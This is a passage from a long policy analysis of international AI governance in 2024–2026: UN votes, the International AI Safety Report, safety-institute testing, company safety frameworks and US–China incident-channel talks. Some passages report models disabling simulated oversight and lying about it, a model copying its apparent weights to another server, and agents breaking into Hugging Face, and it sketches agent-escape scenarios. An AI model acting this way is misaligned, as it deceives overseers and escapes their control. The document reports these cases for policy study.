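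The American representative described the panel and the dialogue as a "significant overreach of the UN's mandate and competence", according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Appoints Artificial Intelligence Panel, Names Joint Inspection Unit Members*. She wanted the UN to concentrate on peace and security, human rights and humanitarian aid. Broadband Breakfast's *UN Approves Scientific Panel on Impact of AI, U.S. Votes 'No'* quotes two further objections, that the selection had not been transparent and that authoritarian governments might influence international bodies to promote "controlled surveillance societies". Guterres responded to the objection about transparency by saying that the 40 panel members had come from more than 2,600 candidates after an independent review.

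The second objection is hard to assess from the list alone. Lederer reports in *UN approves 40-member scientific panel on the impact of artificial intelligence* that two members are from the United States and two are from China. The two Americans are Vipin Kumar, who works on AI and data mining, and Martha Palmer, a linguist. Members serve in a personal capacity, but a professor in Shanghai may have less freedom to contradict his government than one in Minnesota. Still, four people out of 40 can't settle the panel's findings.

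Ukraine abstained mainly because it objected to the Russian expert, Andrei Neznamov, over his links with Russian institutions, including a leading state-owned bank. Its representative supported the panel itself, so the abstention doesn't show that Ukraine was undecided about scientific advice on AI.

The United States' isolation is the most useful evidence from the meeting. Cyprus welcomed the panel on behalf of the EU and 15 other countries, including Australia, Canada, Israel, Norway, South Korea and Switzerland. Britain wanted the experts to publish their procedures for using evidence and handling disagreement. China wanted them to treat capacity-building as a "core issue". American and Chinese priorities had little in common, but most of America's allies were willing to work with China on a scientific panel even though the United States was not.

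The panel published a preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than five months after its members' terms began, and governments met for the first global dialogue in Geneva on 6 and 7 July. Under resolution 79/325, the panel also briefs the Assembly up to twice a year, and a United Nations transcript records one such meeting. The panel and the dialogue both serve to exchange information, the second level of coordination, but that information is mostly published research. Neither can require a government or a company to disclose what it knows about an unreleased model.

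### The Russian draft of November 2026

That autumn Russia took a draft resolution to the Second Committee, the General Assembly's committee on economic and financial questions. Belarus, Burkina Faso, North Korea and Nicaragua co-sponsored it. According to 72news's *Комитет ГА ООН одобрил российскую резолюцию об искусственном интеллекте* (2026), the draft's title referred to support for the functioning of the scientific panel and the global dialogue. Members could therefore appear to be voting again on the two institutions they had created by consensus 15 months earlier.

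The 13-point draft affirmed a central role for the UN in discussing non-military AI and called for respect for human rights at every stage of an AI system's life. Sputnik's *Russia Challenges Western Grip on AI with UN Initiative* (2026), from a Russian state news agency, adds that the draft opposed the monopolisation of AI by a small group of countries and corporations and sought wider access for developing countries. *Россия добилась одобрения проекта резолюции по ИИ*, from the Russian news site Life, also mentions linguistic and cultural diversity, and reports a claim by Dmitry Chumakov, Russia's deputy UN ambassador, that his delegation had taken account of proposals from various regional groups.

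The committee approved the draft by 79 votes to 57. EconoTimes' *UN committee approves AI governance draft after divided vote* (2026) dates the vote to 25 November, but the Russian mission dates it to 24 November. The earlier date must be right, because Sputnik published the result at 04:49 UTC on the 25th, when it was shortly before midnight on the 24th in New York.

Sources also disagree about the number of abstentions. EconoTimes, which relied on the UN press release "Second Committee Approves 13 Resolutions, amid Divisions over AI Governance, International Trade", gives 47, while Russian outlets give 42. Turnout slightly favours the higher figure. With 47 abstentions, the total would be 183 delegations rather than 178, and 183 also voted on a draft about sand and dust storms that the committee approved. But a trade draft in the same batch also drew 47 abstentions, so somebody may have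 copied the number from one vote to the other.

Neither figure changes the result, because abstentions do not count towards the required majority, and Russia won 58% of the votes for or against. Chumakov's claim that most delegations did not believe the arguments of countries trying to delay important decisions is more doubtful. On either count, the 79 delegations that voted with Russia were less than half of those taking part, and at least 99 opposed the draft or abstained.

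The explanations of vote, as EconoTimes summarises them, were mostly about procedure:

- The United States said that the draft favoured particular technologies and approaches instead of treating them equally.
- Britain said the vote itself showed that the text lacked consensus.
- Ireland, speaking for the EU, said the draft departed from an earlier commitment and tried to influence a separate UN process on digital policy before members had discussed its substance.
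- Canada, speaking also for Australia and New Zealand, called its objections mainly procedural.
- Mexico voted in favour but wanted members to respect the mandates that the Assembly had already given the panel and the dialogue.
- Zambia abstained because there was no secure funding for poorer countries to take part meaningfully in the second dialogue.

The EU was probably referring to the review process for the Global Digital Compact, since the dialogue's results go to that review under resolution 79/325. Russia replied that its draft did not duplicate any existing process. Cuba said developing countries needed a meaningful role in creating AI as well as in governing it.

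All UN members sit on the Second Committee, so the plenary usually confirms the committee's decisions. The plenary was due to consider the draft in December. Formal adoption would make the text a non-binding resolution but would not change the 57 opponents' view of it.

The table sets this vote beside the earlier decisions. For votes, the three numbers are those in favour, against and abstaining.

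| Text or decision | Date | Support | United States | China | Severe risks from frontier AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Seoul Ministerial Statement | May 2024 | 27 countries and the EU | Joined | Did not join | Evasion of oversight; chemical and biological weapons |
| Global Digital Compact | September 2024 | No vote | No objection | No objection | AI risks in general |
| Paris statement | February 2025 | About 60 | Refused | Joined | Brief reference to earlier summits |
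| Resolution 79/325 | August 2025 | No vote | No objection | No objection | Panel to assess AI risks |
| Panel members | February 2026 | 117–2–2 | Against | For | Not at issue |
| New Delhi Declaration | February 2026 | 88 at publication, including organisations | Joined | Joined | Very little |
| Russian draft in committee | November 2026 | 79–57, with 42 or 47 abstentions | Against | For | None reported |

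In February 2026, the United States opposed a scientific panel but endorsed a summit declaration that 87 other parties had accepted. It accepts some multilateral texts on AI, but seems more willing to accept a text that comes from a partner government and creates no standing body than one that strengthens the UN.

### What divided the November vote

The EU, Australia, Canada, Norway and Switzerland all welcomed the panel in February. Nine months later, these Western governments voted against a draft whose title expressed support for it, but they had not turned against the panel itself.

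The committee does not usually vote this way on technology and development. In a United Nations voting record from autumn 2025, only Argentina and the United States opposed a text on information technology for development, and Israel abstained. The United States fairly routinely votes against such texts. It also opposed several of the 12 drafts in EconoTimes' *UN committee approves 12 draft resolutions on development* (2026), most of which went to a vote. The AI vote needs explaining because more than 50 other countries joined the United States.

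Political systems only partly explain how states voted. The opponents that spoke or are named are nearly all democracies, but the supporters are much more mixed. Nakanune's *Комитет ООН поддержал российскую резолюцию по регулированию ИИ* (2026) lists Brazil, Egypt, India, Iran, Qatar and China as supporters, and Mexico also voted in favour. Brazil, India and Mexico hold competitive elections, and Russia needed their votes to claim that the draft had broad appeal.

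Income fits the known votes somewhat better. Most of the known opponents are rich, and most of the known supporters are low- or middle-income countries with an obvious interest in cheaper access to AI. Qatar and Russia itself, which the World Bank has classed as high-income since 2024, are exceptions among the supporters. Paraguay, a middle-income country, voted against. Zambia's abstention shows that a poor country can want help with AI and still doubt that a particular text will provide it.

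Alliances with the United States predict votes less well than one might expect. Washington's closest partners voted with it in November, but in February only Paraguay had. Brazil, Egypt and Qatar are all designated "major non-NATO allies" of the United States, and all three voted for the Russian draft. The European votes more likely reflect hostility to Russia since its invasion of Ukraine than loyalty to an American policy that Europe had just rejected.

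That leaves the sponsor as a possible explanation for the opposition to Russia's resolution. China's 2024 resolution on capacity-building is the closest comparison because it dealt with many of the same subjects. Vedomosti's *В Генассамблее ООН приняли резолюцию по ИИ, предложенную Россией* (2026) compares the two and says that 140 countries supported China's. There was no vote on that resolution, so the figure presumably refers to sponsors. Even so, the Chinese text met no recorded opposition, whereas Russia's had four co-sponsors and 57 opponents.

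The reverse happened in 2024, when the Netherlands and South Korea led a draft on AI in the military domain. The Assembly's disarmament committee approved it by 165 votes to two. The United Nations' *Fourteen New Drafts, Including on Implications of Artificial Intelligence in Military Domain* reports that Russia and North Korea voted against it and that Belarus and Nicaragua were among the six abstentions. Four of the five governments behind the 2026 draft had therefore declined to support a nearly unanimous text from American allies. They may have disliked its contents, though, since Russia sees no reason for extra restrictions on military AI.

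Resolutions linked to Russia do not always split the Assembly this way. The August 2025 resolution on the Commonwealth of Independent States, in which Russia is by far the largest member, passed by 114 votes to one, with 19 abstentions. Western governments were apparently willing to let it pass, but the AI draft dealt with institutions they cared about and contained language on monopoly that some would read as aimed at American companies and the governments that protect them.

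The way Russia prepared the draft probably made matters worse. Spain and Costa Rica had led the negotiations on resolution 79/325 on behalf of all members, and the most contentious proposals were dropped before the talks ended. Russia brought its own text with four close partners, and members who thought it reopened that agreement had to amend it, accept it or vote it down.

The comparisons suggest that Russia's sponsorship and its handling of the process explain most of the Western opposition, and that access to technology explains much of the support. But the evidence is incomplete. Even if all 27 EU members voted with Ireland, the available accounts identify only 36 of the 57 opponents and about a dozen of the 79 supporters. A full comparison would need the complete roll call, each country's income and its votes on other Russian texts.

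### How far it was a vote on AI safety

The vote on the Russian draft was a poor measure of support for regulating frontier AI. By all accounts, the draft did not ask anyone to test a model, report an accident or limit development. The EU opposed it despite having the strictest binding rules for frontier developers. Britain opposed it two months after its foreign secretary had told the Security Council that he wanted a single set of global standards. Russia, the sponsor, wants each state to decide on controls for itself.

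India's vote is just as hard to interpret. It could reflect support for the UN, interest in technology transfer, a wish to stay on good terms with Moscow, or all three. India had already signed on to Seoul's more specific warning about models that evade oversight, and that signature is better evidence of its view of frontier risk than the November vote.

Many governments besides Russia's are concerned about monopoly. Arevik Martirosyan, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, cites a 2025 report by UNCTAD, the UN's trade and development body, to support her argument that a few multinational companies effectively define the rules. But a government can want to break up that concentration so that more countries can build powerful models, which might make loss of control more likely. Wider access and greater safety are separate aims, so a government's vote on a text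 that promotes access is weak evidence of its position on safety.

A 2025 vote on nuclear weapons came closer to the problem of human control, although it concerned military AI. The draft demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems that use AI. According to a United Nations account, the vote was 118 to nine, with 44 abstentions, and the opponents included the United States, Britain, France, Russia and North Korea. Western states split, and several nuclear-armed states opposed a rule that would have applied to them.

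This vote also mixed AI with another issue, because the draft tied its demand to the total elimination of nuclear weapons, which most nuclear powers resist for reasons unrelated to AI. But unlike the 2026 draft, it included a demand that particular governments accept a limit on something they might otherwise do. States aligned differently as a result, and China was not among the nine. Negotiators who want to predict reactions to a limit on frontier development would probably learn more from votes of this kind than from the November vote.

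### Rival groupings outside the UN

While states argued over the UN's role, the two leading AI powers tried to organise other countries around themselves. In July 2025 Li Qiang, China's premier, proposed a World AI Cooperation Organization, with Shanghai as its likely headquarters. Beijing has promoted it as a way to share technology and help developing countries build capacity, the subjects that won China many sponsors at the UN in 2024. It has also said the organisation should complement the UN, though a body based in China would give Beijing more influence over the agenda than it has at the UN.

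The United States has built its AI groupings around the supply chain. Under the Pax Silica declaration of December 2025, it and several partners agreed to cooperate on securing supplies of chips, minerals and other inputs for AI, and it led another supply-chain pact in November 2026. This is consistent with its representative's statement to the General Assembly in February, which supported "like-minded nations working together" on AI rather than giving authority to international bodies.

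The two projects attract members by offering access to technology, and neither mainly aims to set safety limits. They could still affect coordination on safety. A country that depends on one side for chips or models may find it harder to accept the other side's tests, and two sets of technical standards would make results harder to compare. On the other hand, smaller groups can agree faster than 193 states, and a supply-chain group that includes the main chipmakers would have a means of enforcement that no summit has had.

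So far the groupings have not sorted countries into fixed camps. India joined Pax Silica in February 2026, the same month it persuaded both the United States and China to endorse its summit declaration, and in November it voted with China and Russia. Other countries with something to gain from both sides have good reason to keep working with both for as long as they can.

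## What was carried out after the declarations

The Bletchley Declaration and the General Assembly's resolutions on AI are not binding, so their value depends on what governments and companies did afterwards. Within about two years there was an international scientific report, a network of government testing institutes, a dozen company safety policies and several laws.

The order of events does not prove that the declarations caused any of these. ChatGPT's release in November 2022 had already alarmed many governments, which could have led to both the summit and the institutes. The summit also probably prompted some action before it took place. According to the UK government, seven companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, published safety policies on 27 October 2023, five days before governments agreed the Declaration. Britain had announced the summit in June and had asked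 for the policies. Better evidence of cause would be a written mandate, a burst of activity just before an agreed deadline, or a clear difference between those who signed and those who did not.

### The International AI Safety Report

The International AI Safety Report has the clearest link to Bletchley, because governments there agreed to support it and Britain appointed its chair, Yoshua Bengio. An interim version came out in May 2024, the first full edition in January 2025 and the second in February 2026 (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Without the summit, other people would still have surveyed AI risks, but probably not with reviewers nominated by China, India and Saudi Arabia. Judging by the UN's scientific panel, governments might have arranged something similar anyway, about two years later.

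More than 30 people write the report. They send early drafts to outside specialists, then a combined draft to the governments' nominees, companies, civil society organisations and a group of senior researchers. The nominees comment on technical points, but the writers decide what to publish. They state that the text does not necessarily represent the views of any government that supported it.

This arrangement may explain why the report became narrower while the summit declarations became broader. The 2025 edition covered bias, privacy, copyright and environmental effects. Bengio and colleagues dropped these subjects in 2026 to concentrate on risks from the most capable models, leaving the broader concerns to others, including the UN panel. No government had to endorse the wording, so none needed to see its own priorities in it. Ministers could express their priorities in the forewords. Britain's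 AI minister, Kanishka Narayan, wrote about trust, adoption and prosperity, while his Indian counterpart, Ashwini Vaishnaw, wanted fair access to computing power and data.

Twenty-nine countries, the EU, the OECD and the UN nominated reviewers for the 2026 edition. The 29 were all the countries that joined the Declaration in 2023 except the United States, plus Mexico and New Zealand. As late as July 2025, the UK government's *International AI Safety Report* listed a lawyer from the US Commerce Department as a nominee. Bengio later confirmed that American officials had commented on drafts but declined to back the final version. It is unclear whether they objected to the content. The United States had also left the World Health Organization and the Paris climate agreement that January, so its absence is only weak evidence that it rejected the findings.

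China stayed in the process, with Yi Zeng of the Chinese Academy of Sciences as its nominee and two Tsinghua University professors among the senior advisers. The companies that reviewed the draft included OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and Meta, but no Chinese developer. China's participation does not mean that it or its companies accept every finding.

Bengio and colleagues describe dangers from misuse that are already visible. Criminals and groups linked to governments use AI in cyberattacks, and an AI agent in one competition found 77% of the vulnerabilities in real software. In 2025, several developers released models with extra safeguards because they could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons.

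Their definition of loss of control is stricter than the usual one, covering only cases in which an AI system operates outside anyone's control and regaining control is impossible or extremely costly. To cause this, a system would need the ability to undermine human control, a tendency to use that ability, and enough access to do harm. They concluded that current systems lacked the necessary abilities, although early signs had appeared in laboratories. Some models, told to achieve a goal "at all costs", disabled simulated oversight and then made false statements about what they had done. In at least one experiment, a model copied files that researchers had presented as its own weights to a new server. Outside the laboratory, models still could not reliably complete some steps needed to copy themselves, such as passing the identity checks for renting cloud computers.

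These conclusions use research published before December 2025, and some of them already look dated. The report said that agents reliably failed at longer tasks and lost track of their progress. Five months after it came out, hundreds of agents broke into Hugging Face. The attack probably does not meet the strict definition of loss of control, but the agents were much more capable than that passage suggests. An annual report will often have this problem, and two interim updates had already come out between the first edition and the second.

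Experts disagree about how likely loss of control is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities or that monitoring will catch dangerous behaviour in time. Bengio and colleagues trace the dispute to different expectations about what future systems will be able to do, how they will tend to behave and where people will use them. They do not try to settle it by estimating a probability.

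The report does describe "a high degree of convergence" on the core findings: AI is improving faster than many experts expected, the evidence for several risks has grown substantially, and risk management is improving but remains insufficient. Governments with very different estimates of the danger can accept all of this, just as they could accept the Bletchley Declaration. The report gives them a common set of facts, but it has not removed the disagreement that matters most for limits on development.

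It is also hard to find a government decision that the report changed. A few weeks after the first edition came out, the organisers in Paris relegated discussion of it to a back room, according to *What Comes After the Paris AI Summit?* by RUSI, a British defence think tank.

### The safety institutes and their network

Britain presented its AI Safety Institute at Bletchley as the first in the world. It grew out of a taskforce that the government had promised £100 million in spring 2023, before it announced the summit. The United States announced its own institute the same week. Even without the Declaration, both governments would probably have built some capacity to test models, though perhaps under another name.

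The summits contributed more to the network that connects the institutes. At Bletchley, governments resolved to support international research on frontier safety, and in Seoul in May 2024 a smaller group agreed to link their institutes. AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026) lists ten network members: Australia, Canada, the European Union, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. All except Kenya were also listed in the Bletchley statement about testing. Only nine of the 28 countries that joined the Declaration belong to the network in their own right.

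Support for the testing statement therefore predicted later conduct much better than support for the Declaration did. The statement may not have caused that conduct, because governments that trusted one another and wanted to test models had reason both to back the statement and to build institutes.

Few safety institutes' budgets are easy to find. Wikipedia's *Artificial intelligence safety institute* gives Canada's as CA$50 million over five years. Private investment in generative AI was $33.9 billion worldwide in 2024, according to the International AI Safety Report. France created its institute, INESIA, on 31 January 2025, ten days before it opened the Paris summit. The summit probably influenced at least the date, since a host without an institute would have looked odd.

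The American institute followed Britain's in dropping "Safety" from its name and became CAISI in June 2025. The UK government's *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement and evaluations driven forward* announced that, after talks in San Diego in December 2025, the network had become the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, with Britain as coordinator. MLex's *Global AI safety network latest to drop 'safety' from name* treated the network's new name as part of a trend, although the Canadian and Singaporean institutes have kept "Safety" in their names.

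The new name describes what the network mostly does. Its founding mission statement, published as the Government of Canada's *The International Network of AI Safety Institutes*, already listed research and testing among four priorities. Members completed their first guide to good practice around the time they met in Seoul in July 2026. According to AISI, the guide advises outside evaluators on choosing benchmarks (standard sets of test tasks), making results comparable, getting a model to show its full abilities and keeping proper logs. As described, it covers how to measure a model but not which results would make the model too dangerous to release.

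Canada's institute also published an argument for being as open as possible about tests, except for details that could help attackers, such as weapons data or ways around a model's safeguards. This exception is sensible, but it covers much of what governments would most want to know about a rival's model.

### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint testing exercises, and their main lessons are about the tests themselves. In the first, in late 2024, American, British and Singaporean experts led tests of Meta's Llama 3.1 405B. They examined its general academic knowledge, ability to work in several languages and tendency to invent facts when summarising a text. Small differences in method affected the scores, so two institutes could test the same model in good faith and publish different results.

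Singapore led the second exercise, which tested whether safeguards work equally well across languages. The testers gave two open models, Mistral Large and Gemma 2, more than 6,000 newly translated prompts in ten languages, including English, Mandarin, Farsi, Kiswahili and Telugu. The prompts covered violent and non-violent crime, privacy, intellectual property and attempts to bypass safeguards. The strength of the safeguards varied with the language and the type of harm. The testers also used another AI model to grade the answers, and its grades did not always match those of human reviewers. A government that relied on automated grading in its own language could overestimate how safe a model was elsewhere.

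The third exercise, in 2025, tested agents. Singapore led the work on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and Britain led the work on cyberattacks. The participants concentrated on how to run such tests and said little about how the models performed. Their published accounts of the second and third exercises list institutes from every member except the United States.

These exercises were coordination on common tests, the third of the four levels, but they required little of anyone. Llama, Mistral Large and Gemma had published weights, so no company had to open an unreleased model to foreign officials. The exercises also tested for milder dangers than those in the Bletchley testing statement. The joint test of Kimi K3 in July 2026 came closer to national security, but only Britain and the United States carried it out.

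### China's work beside the network

China does not belong to the network. It has its own safety bodies, including the Beijing Institute of AI Safety and Governance, which Zeng leads, and it brings foreign experts into its projects. One result is *Frontier AI Safety and Governance* (2026), which the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing, published in November. Zeng led the project with Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, the Cambridge researcher who had called the Bletchley Declaration an important step. Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei, Tencent and Britain's national standards body contributed, but none of the network's institutes did.

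One study used public information and 22 indicators to assess how prepared 24 countries were for frontier risks. Most had institutions in place but were weaker on technical testing, verification and accountability. Fewer than 30% had reasonably stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. Because the study relied on public information, it may miss secret arrangements and give too much credit to those that exist only on paper. Even so, the result is poor almost three years after 28 countries resolved to cooperate on these risks.

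World Internet Conference experts also want coordinated testing and a way to check whether developers keep their safety promises. They consider crime, false information and damage to critical systems the most pressing dangers, and want forward-looking study of catastrophic risk because its causes are poorly understood. Most of this would fit in a document from the network. Some people also take part on both sides. Zeng was China's nominee for the International AI Safety Report, and Ó hÉigeartaigh was one of its informal reviewers. So scientists can exchange ideas fairly easily, but the government institutes that test models remain in separate groups.

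### What companies promised in Seoul

Companies promised more in Seoul than governments had at Bletchley. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) lists sixteen developers that agreed to the commitments on 21 May 2024, including China's Zhipu (Z.ai), and others that joined later.

According to the law firm Freshfields, each company would publish a safety framework before the Paris summit in February 2025, defining the thresholds at which a model's risks would become intolerable. It would not develop or deploy a model if its safeguards could not keep the risks below those thresholds. On paper this is a limit on development, the most demanding level of coordination, but each company sets its own thresholds and decides for itself whether a model has reached them. Bengio welcomed the commitments but said that formal regulation would have to back them up,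 according to Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit 16 AI firms make voluntary safety commitments*.

A month after the deadline, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed 11 published policies, one of them a draft from xAI. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* later counted 12, when 20 companies had made the commitments. Nine of the 12 are from American companies, and the others are from Cohere of Canada, Naver of South Korea and G42 of the United Arab Emirates. None is from a Chinese signatory. Seventeen Chinese companies made separate safety pledges through an industry alliance in December 2024, but those pledges did not fulfil the promise Zhipu had made in Seoul.

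The promise made at Seoul cannot explain all 12 policies, because some came before it. Anthropic published the first in September 2023, before Bletchley, OpenAI followed that December, and Google DeepMind published its own a few days before the Seoul summit. The link to Seoul is much stronger for Meta, Microsoft, Amazon, Cohere, G42 and xAI, which all published in the first half of February 2025, as the deadline arrived. The French hosts were not pressing them to publish. RUSI reports that the official programme had largely dropped the subject, so companies and other participants had to present the frameworks in hotels around Paris. These six most likely published because they had publicly promised to do so by a set date, though some might have published later anyway to keep up with competitors or prepare for European rules.

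The companies' policies still differed after the deadline. The table shows what six companies said they would do at their highest level of risk, based on Bengio and colleagues' summary of the policies in force in late 2025.

| Company | Main dangers covered | Response at the highest level |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, AI that improves itself | Halt development until safeguards meet a set standard |
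| Meta | Cyberattacks, biological and chemical weapons | Stop development |
| Amazon | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, automated AI research | Withhold public release until safeguards are in place |
| Microsoft | Weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks, advanced autonomy | Review further and add safeguards |
| Naver | Loss of control, misuse | Do not deploy |
| Nvidia | Cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction, manipulation, discrimination | Have a committee approve a detailed risk assessment |

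Companies had promised in Seoul not to develop a model if they could not keep its risks tolerable, but only OpenAI and Meta in this group said they would stop building one. Amazon, Naver and the others mainly addressed release. The distinction matters because OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during a test.

### Whether companies kept their promises

It is easy to check whether a company has published a policy, but harder to check whether the company follows it. Researchers scored the 12 policies on 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in much older industries, such as aviation and nuclear power. The highest score, Anthropic's, was only 34%. The scores measure how thorough the documents are by those industries' standards, not whether companies do what they promised.

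There is some evidence that the policies affected decisions. In 2025 several developers announced that a new model had set off an early warning, or that they could not rule out that it had crossed a threshold, and they added safeguards as a precaution. But this evidence comes from the companies themselves, and those most willing to announce such decisions may also be the most careful. Bengio and colleagues find that limited incident reporting and monitoring make it hard to tell how consistently companies apply their policies or how much the policies reduce risk. Outsiders also have no established way to check, before a model is released, a developer's judgement that the risk is acceptable.

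Companies can also loosen their policies. The first version of OpenAI's policy tracked persuasion as a major risk, but the April 2025 version did not. OpenAI also allowed itself to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. Mengesha (2026) notes in *The Coordination Gap in Frontier AI Safety Policies* that Anthropic had a similar clause.

These clauses are defensible for a single company, since its safeguards achieve less once a rival has released something equally dangerous. They are more worrying when several companies have them, because the first to drop its safeguards gives the others a reason to follow. The companies then have the same trust problem as the two 15% states in the worked example.

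Mengesha, a researcher at the University of Amsterdam, focuses mainly on what happens after safeguards fail. Companies have defined in some detail what would make them tighten security or withhold a model, but they have no shared plan for an emergency that involves several of them. In one example, a model copies itself out of its developer's systems but fails to improve itself further. The developer, the cloud provider and the government might all have to act quickly, and might be discussing for the first time who should do what.

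This gap persists partly because a company that prepares for emergencies bears the cost while everyone shares the benefit. A company may also prefer to stay vague, since a published plan limits how freely it can bargain with regulators and competitors. Mengesha proposes a public registry in which developers, cloud providers, infrastructure operators and government agencies would file their plans for a common set of scenarios. Each would state what would trigger action, what it would do and what resources it had set aside. The plans would be checked for gaps and conflicts, and participants could lose a bond if they failed to act as promised.

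Nobody has tested the proposal, which is based on published policies and experience with nuclear accidents and epidemics. Mengesha concedes that companies might file plans they could not carry out, and that a full registry might create false confidence. Mengesha also considers a global scheme unrealistic for now and suggests starting within countries or between close partners, with procedures that others could join later. The attack on Hugging Face four months later, which involved two companies, makes the basic complaint more persuasive.

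### Laws that took up the same ideas

Some governments have since turned similar promises into legal duties. California's SB 53 makes large developers follow the safety frameworks they publish, and New York has a similar law, according to the German Marshall Fund's *Can the Transatlantic Community Align on AI Safety?* South Korea's AI Basic Act, which has its own safety and transparency duties, took effect on 22 January 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *South Korea AI Basic Act*. The EU's AI Act cannot have originated at Bletchley, because the European Commission had already proposed it in 2021. SB 53 closely resembles the Seoul commitments, but California's legislators could have taken the idea from Anthropic's and OpenAI's earlier policies.

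## Talks between the United States and China

National and state laws bind only the companies under their jurisdiction, so any rule that covers both American and Chinese developers requires an agreement between the two governments. Their talks are therefore the most direct evidence of whether governments that distrust each other's AI can agree on anything specific.

### Geneva and Lima, 2024

The American and Chinese governments held their first talks on AI in Geneva on 14 May 2024. The Americans raised China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese complained about American restrictions. They issued no joint statement and held no second round before President Biden left office.

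Six months later, at a summit in Lima, Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans must keep control of the decision to use nuclear weapons. Both governments included this in their written accounts of the meeting. The statement was non-binding and neither country had announced plans to do otherwise, so they probably gave up little by agreeing. But it assigned a particular decision to humans, which is more specific than anything in the Bletchley Declaration. The Geneva talks had looked like a failure, so one fruitless round is weak evidence of what the next might achieve.

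### From Beijing to Washington, May to September 2026

Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026. A few days later, a Chinese foreign ministry spokesman said the two leaders had agreed to hold a government dialogue on AI, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026). Fudan University (2026) thought the visit had made discussion of AI more pragmatic and called the long-term prospects for cooperation promising. Specialists in DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved* were less sure what the new channels would deliver. In September, Stan (2026) pointed out in *The last Trump-Xi AI talks produced nothing. Round two* that the leaders had signed nothing on AI in May and that sales of the chips Washington had licensed for China were still stalled.

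On 20 September the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, and China's vice premier, He Lifeng, met for 12 hours in New York. They also lead the trade talks, so AI was only part of the agenda. The next day Bessent said they had "formalized something called the USA-China AI Dialogues", according to Qazinform's *US, China agree to establish AI security framework ahead of Washington summit*. Bessent also wanted an incident line that would keep the two governments in constant contact.

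Bessent said the next step was to define shared protocols for agents that nobody can control and for the spread of cyber and biological weapons to non-state actors. Neither government gains from these dangers, so they are relatively easy to discuss. His list did not include cyberattacks the two governments may launch against each other.

Roytburg (2026) notes in *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* that officials were discussing guardrails while Trump was publicly rejecting them. At the White House on 24 September, Xi told Trump that the two countries should draw on each other's strengths in AI instead of guarding against each other, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Respect, fairness, reciprocity’*. He also proposed that they jointly prevent the misuse and abuse of AI. The first remark sounds like a complaint about American technology controls, which would mean that Xi raised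 the dispute over chips alongside his offer to cooperate on safety.

The written results came out on 25 and 26 September. Berkowitz's *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions* (2026) reports that the White House announced a communication channel for incidents and a "U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue" on risks and benefits, which is to meet again by November. China's list of eight outcomes included both but called the dialogue a "China-U.S. AI dialogue", according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. reach consensus on eight outcomes in Xi's visit* (2026). Outside that list, the two militaries agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communication as soon as possible.

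The American term, "superintelligence", was only a few days old. Bessent still said "AI" on 21 September, the day before Trump used the new term in his UN speech. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026) reports that, according to the White House, the leaders had agreed on the term. Mint's *US-China AI hotline* reports that China's foreign ministry said only that it "respects the US side's wording", and Chinese statements have kept using "artificial intelligence". The difference in wording probably matters little, since both sides mean the same technology, but the White House had announced an agreement that Beijing did not fully confirm. Something similar happened in November over a more serious matter.

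### What an incident channel needs

Suppose an American company is testing an AI agent, and the agent breaks into and shuts down a Chinese hospital's network. The company has to notice and tell its government. American officials then have to decide whether the incident is serious enough to report to Beijing, and someone with technical knowledge has to explain how to recognise and block the agent. All this has to happen before Chinese officials conclude that the United States has attacked them.

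Paul Triolo, a technology policy specialist at the consultancy DGA-Albright Stonebridge, told VOA that both governments would first have to make major AI companies at home report serious incidents. In the United States, California's SB 53 requires large developers to report critical safety incidents to a state office, but there is no equivalent federal law. Six American companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, have signed a voluntary accord with the White House. On 3 December they agreed on some dates for carrying it out, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). By the end of 2026 each is to hire an outside auditor and announce a process for monitoring whether its models access other systems "in unexpected ways". These steps should help companies notice incidents, but none of the published milestones requires them to report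 incidents to the government.

China has required network operators to report serious cybersecurity incidents since November 2025. Those rules seem better suited to reports from the victim of a break-in than from a developer whose AI agent caused one abroad. China is also drafting a mandatory standard for AI agents, which could close this gap, depending on its reporting requirements.

The two governments also need a common threshold for giving notice. Triolo thinks the likely trigger is an agent gaining unauthorised access to websites or other internet resources in either country. Kyle Chan of Brookings expects the governments to focus on serious physical or economic harm, such as the hospital case. An agent that entered a Chinese company's servers and only copied files would meet Triolo's test but perhaps not Chan's. A low threshold would mean more warnings and more disclosure, while a high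 one might delay a warning until the damage was done. Berkowitz found it unclear in September which incidents would count, and neither government appears to have published a threshold since.

Triolo suggests that dedicated technical staff could work within existing safety institutions or new regulatory bodies. The United States has CAISI, and China has several institutes that study AI safety, so the expertise exists. Neither government appears to have said who will run its end of the channel. Melanie Sisson of Brookings wants both presidents to be told quickly about an incident affecting nuclear command systems, so the staff would also need quick access to their leaders.

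Protecting secrets may be the hardest requirement. Triolo thinks the channel could remain useful in tense periods, but that how long it lasts depends on how the governments protect sensitive information. A government that warns a rival about an escaped agent reveals what the agent can do, and if it explains how the agent broke into a system, it may also reveal a method of attack. The sender could limit a notice to the systems affected, the signs of intrusion and whether the agent is still active. The receiver could then start defending itself without being given a description of the model. No such rules are public, though the governments could have agreed on some in private.

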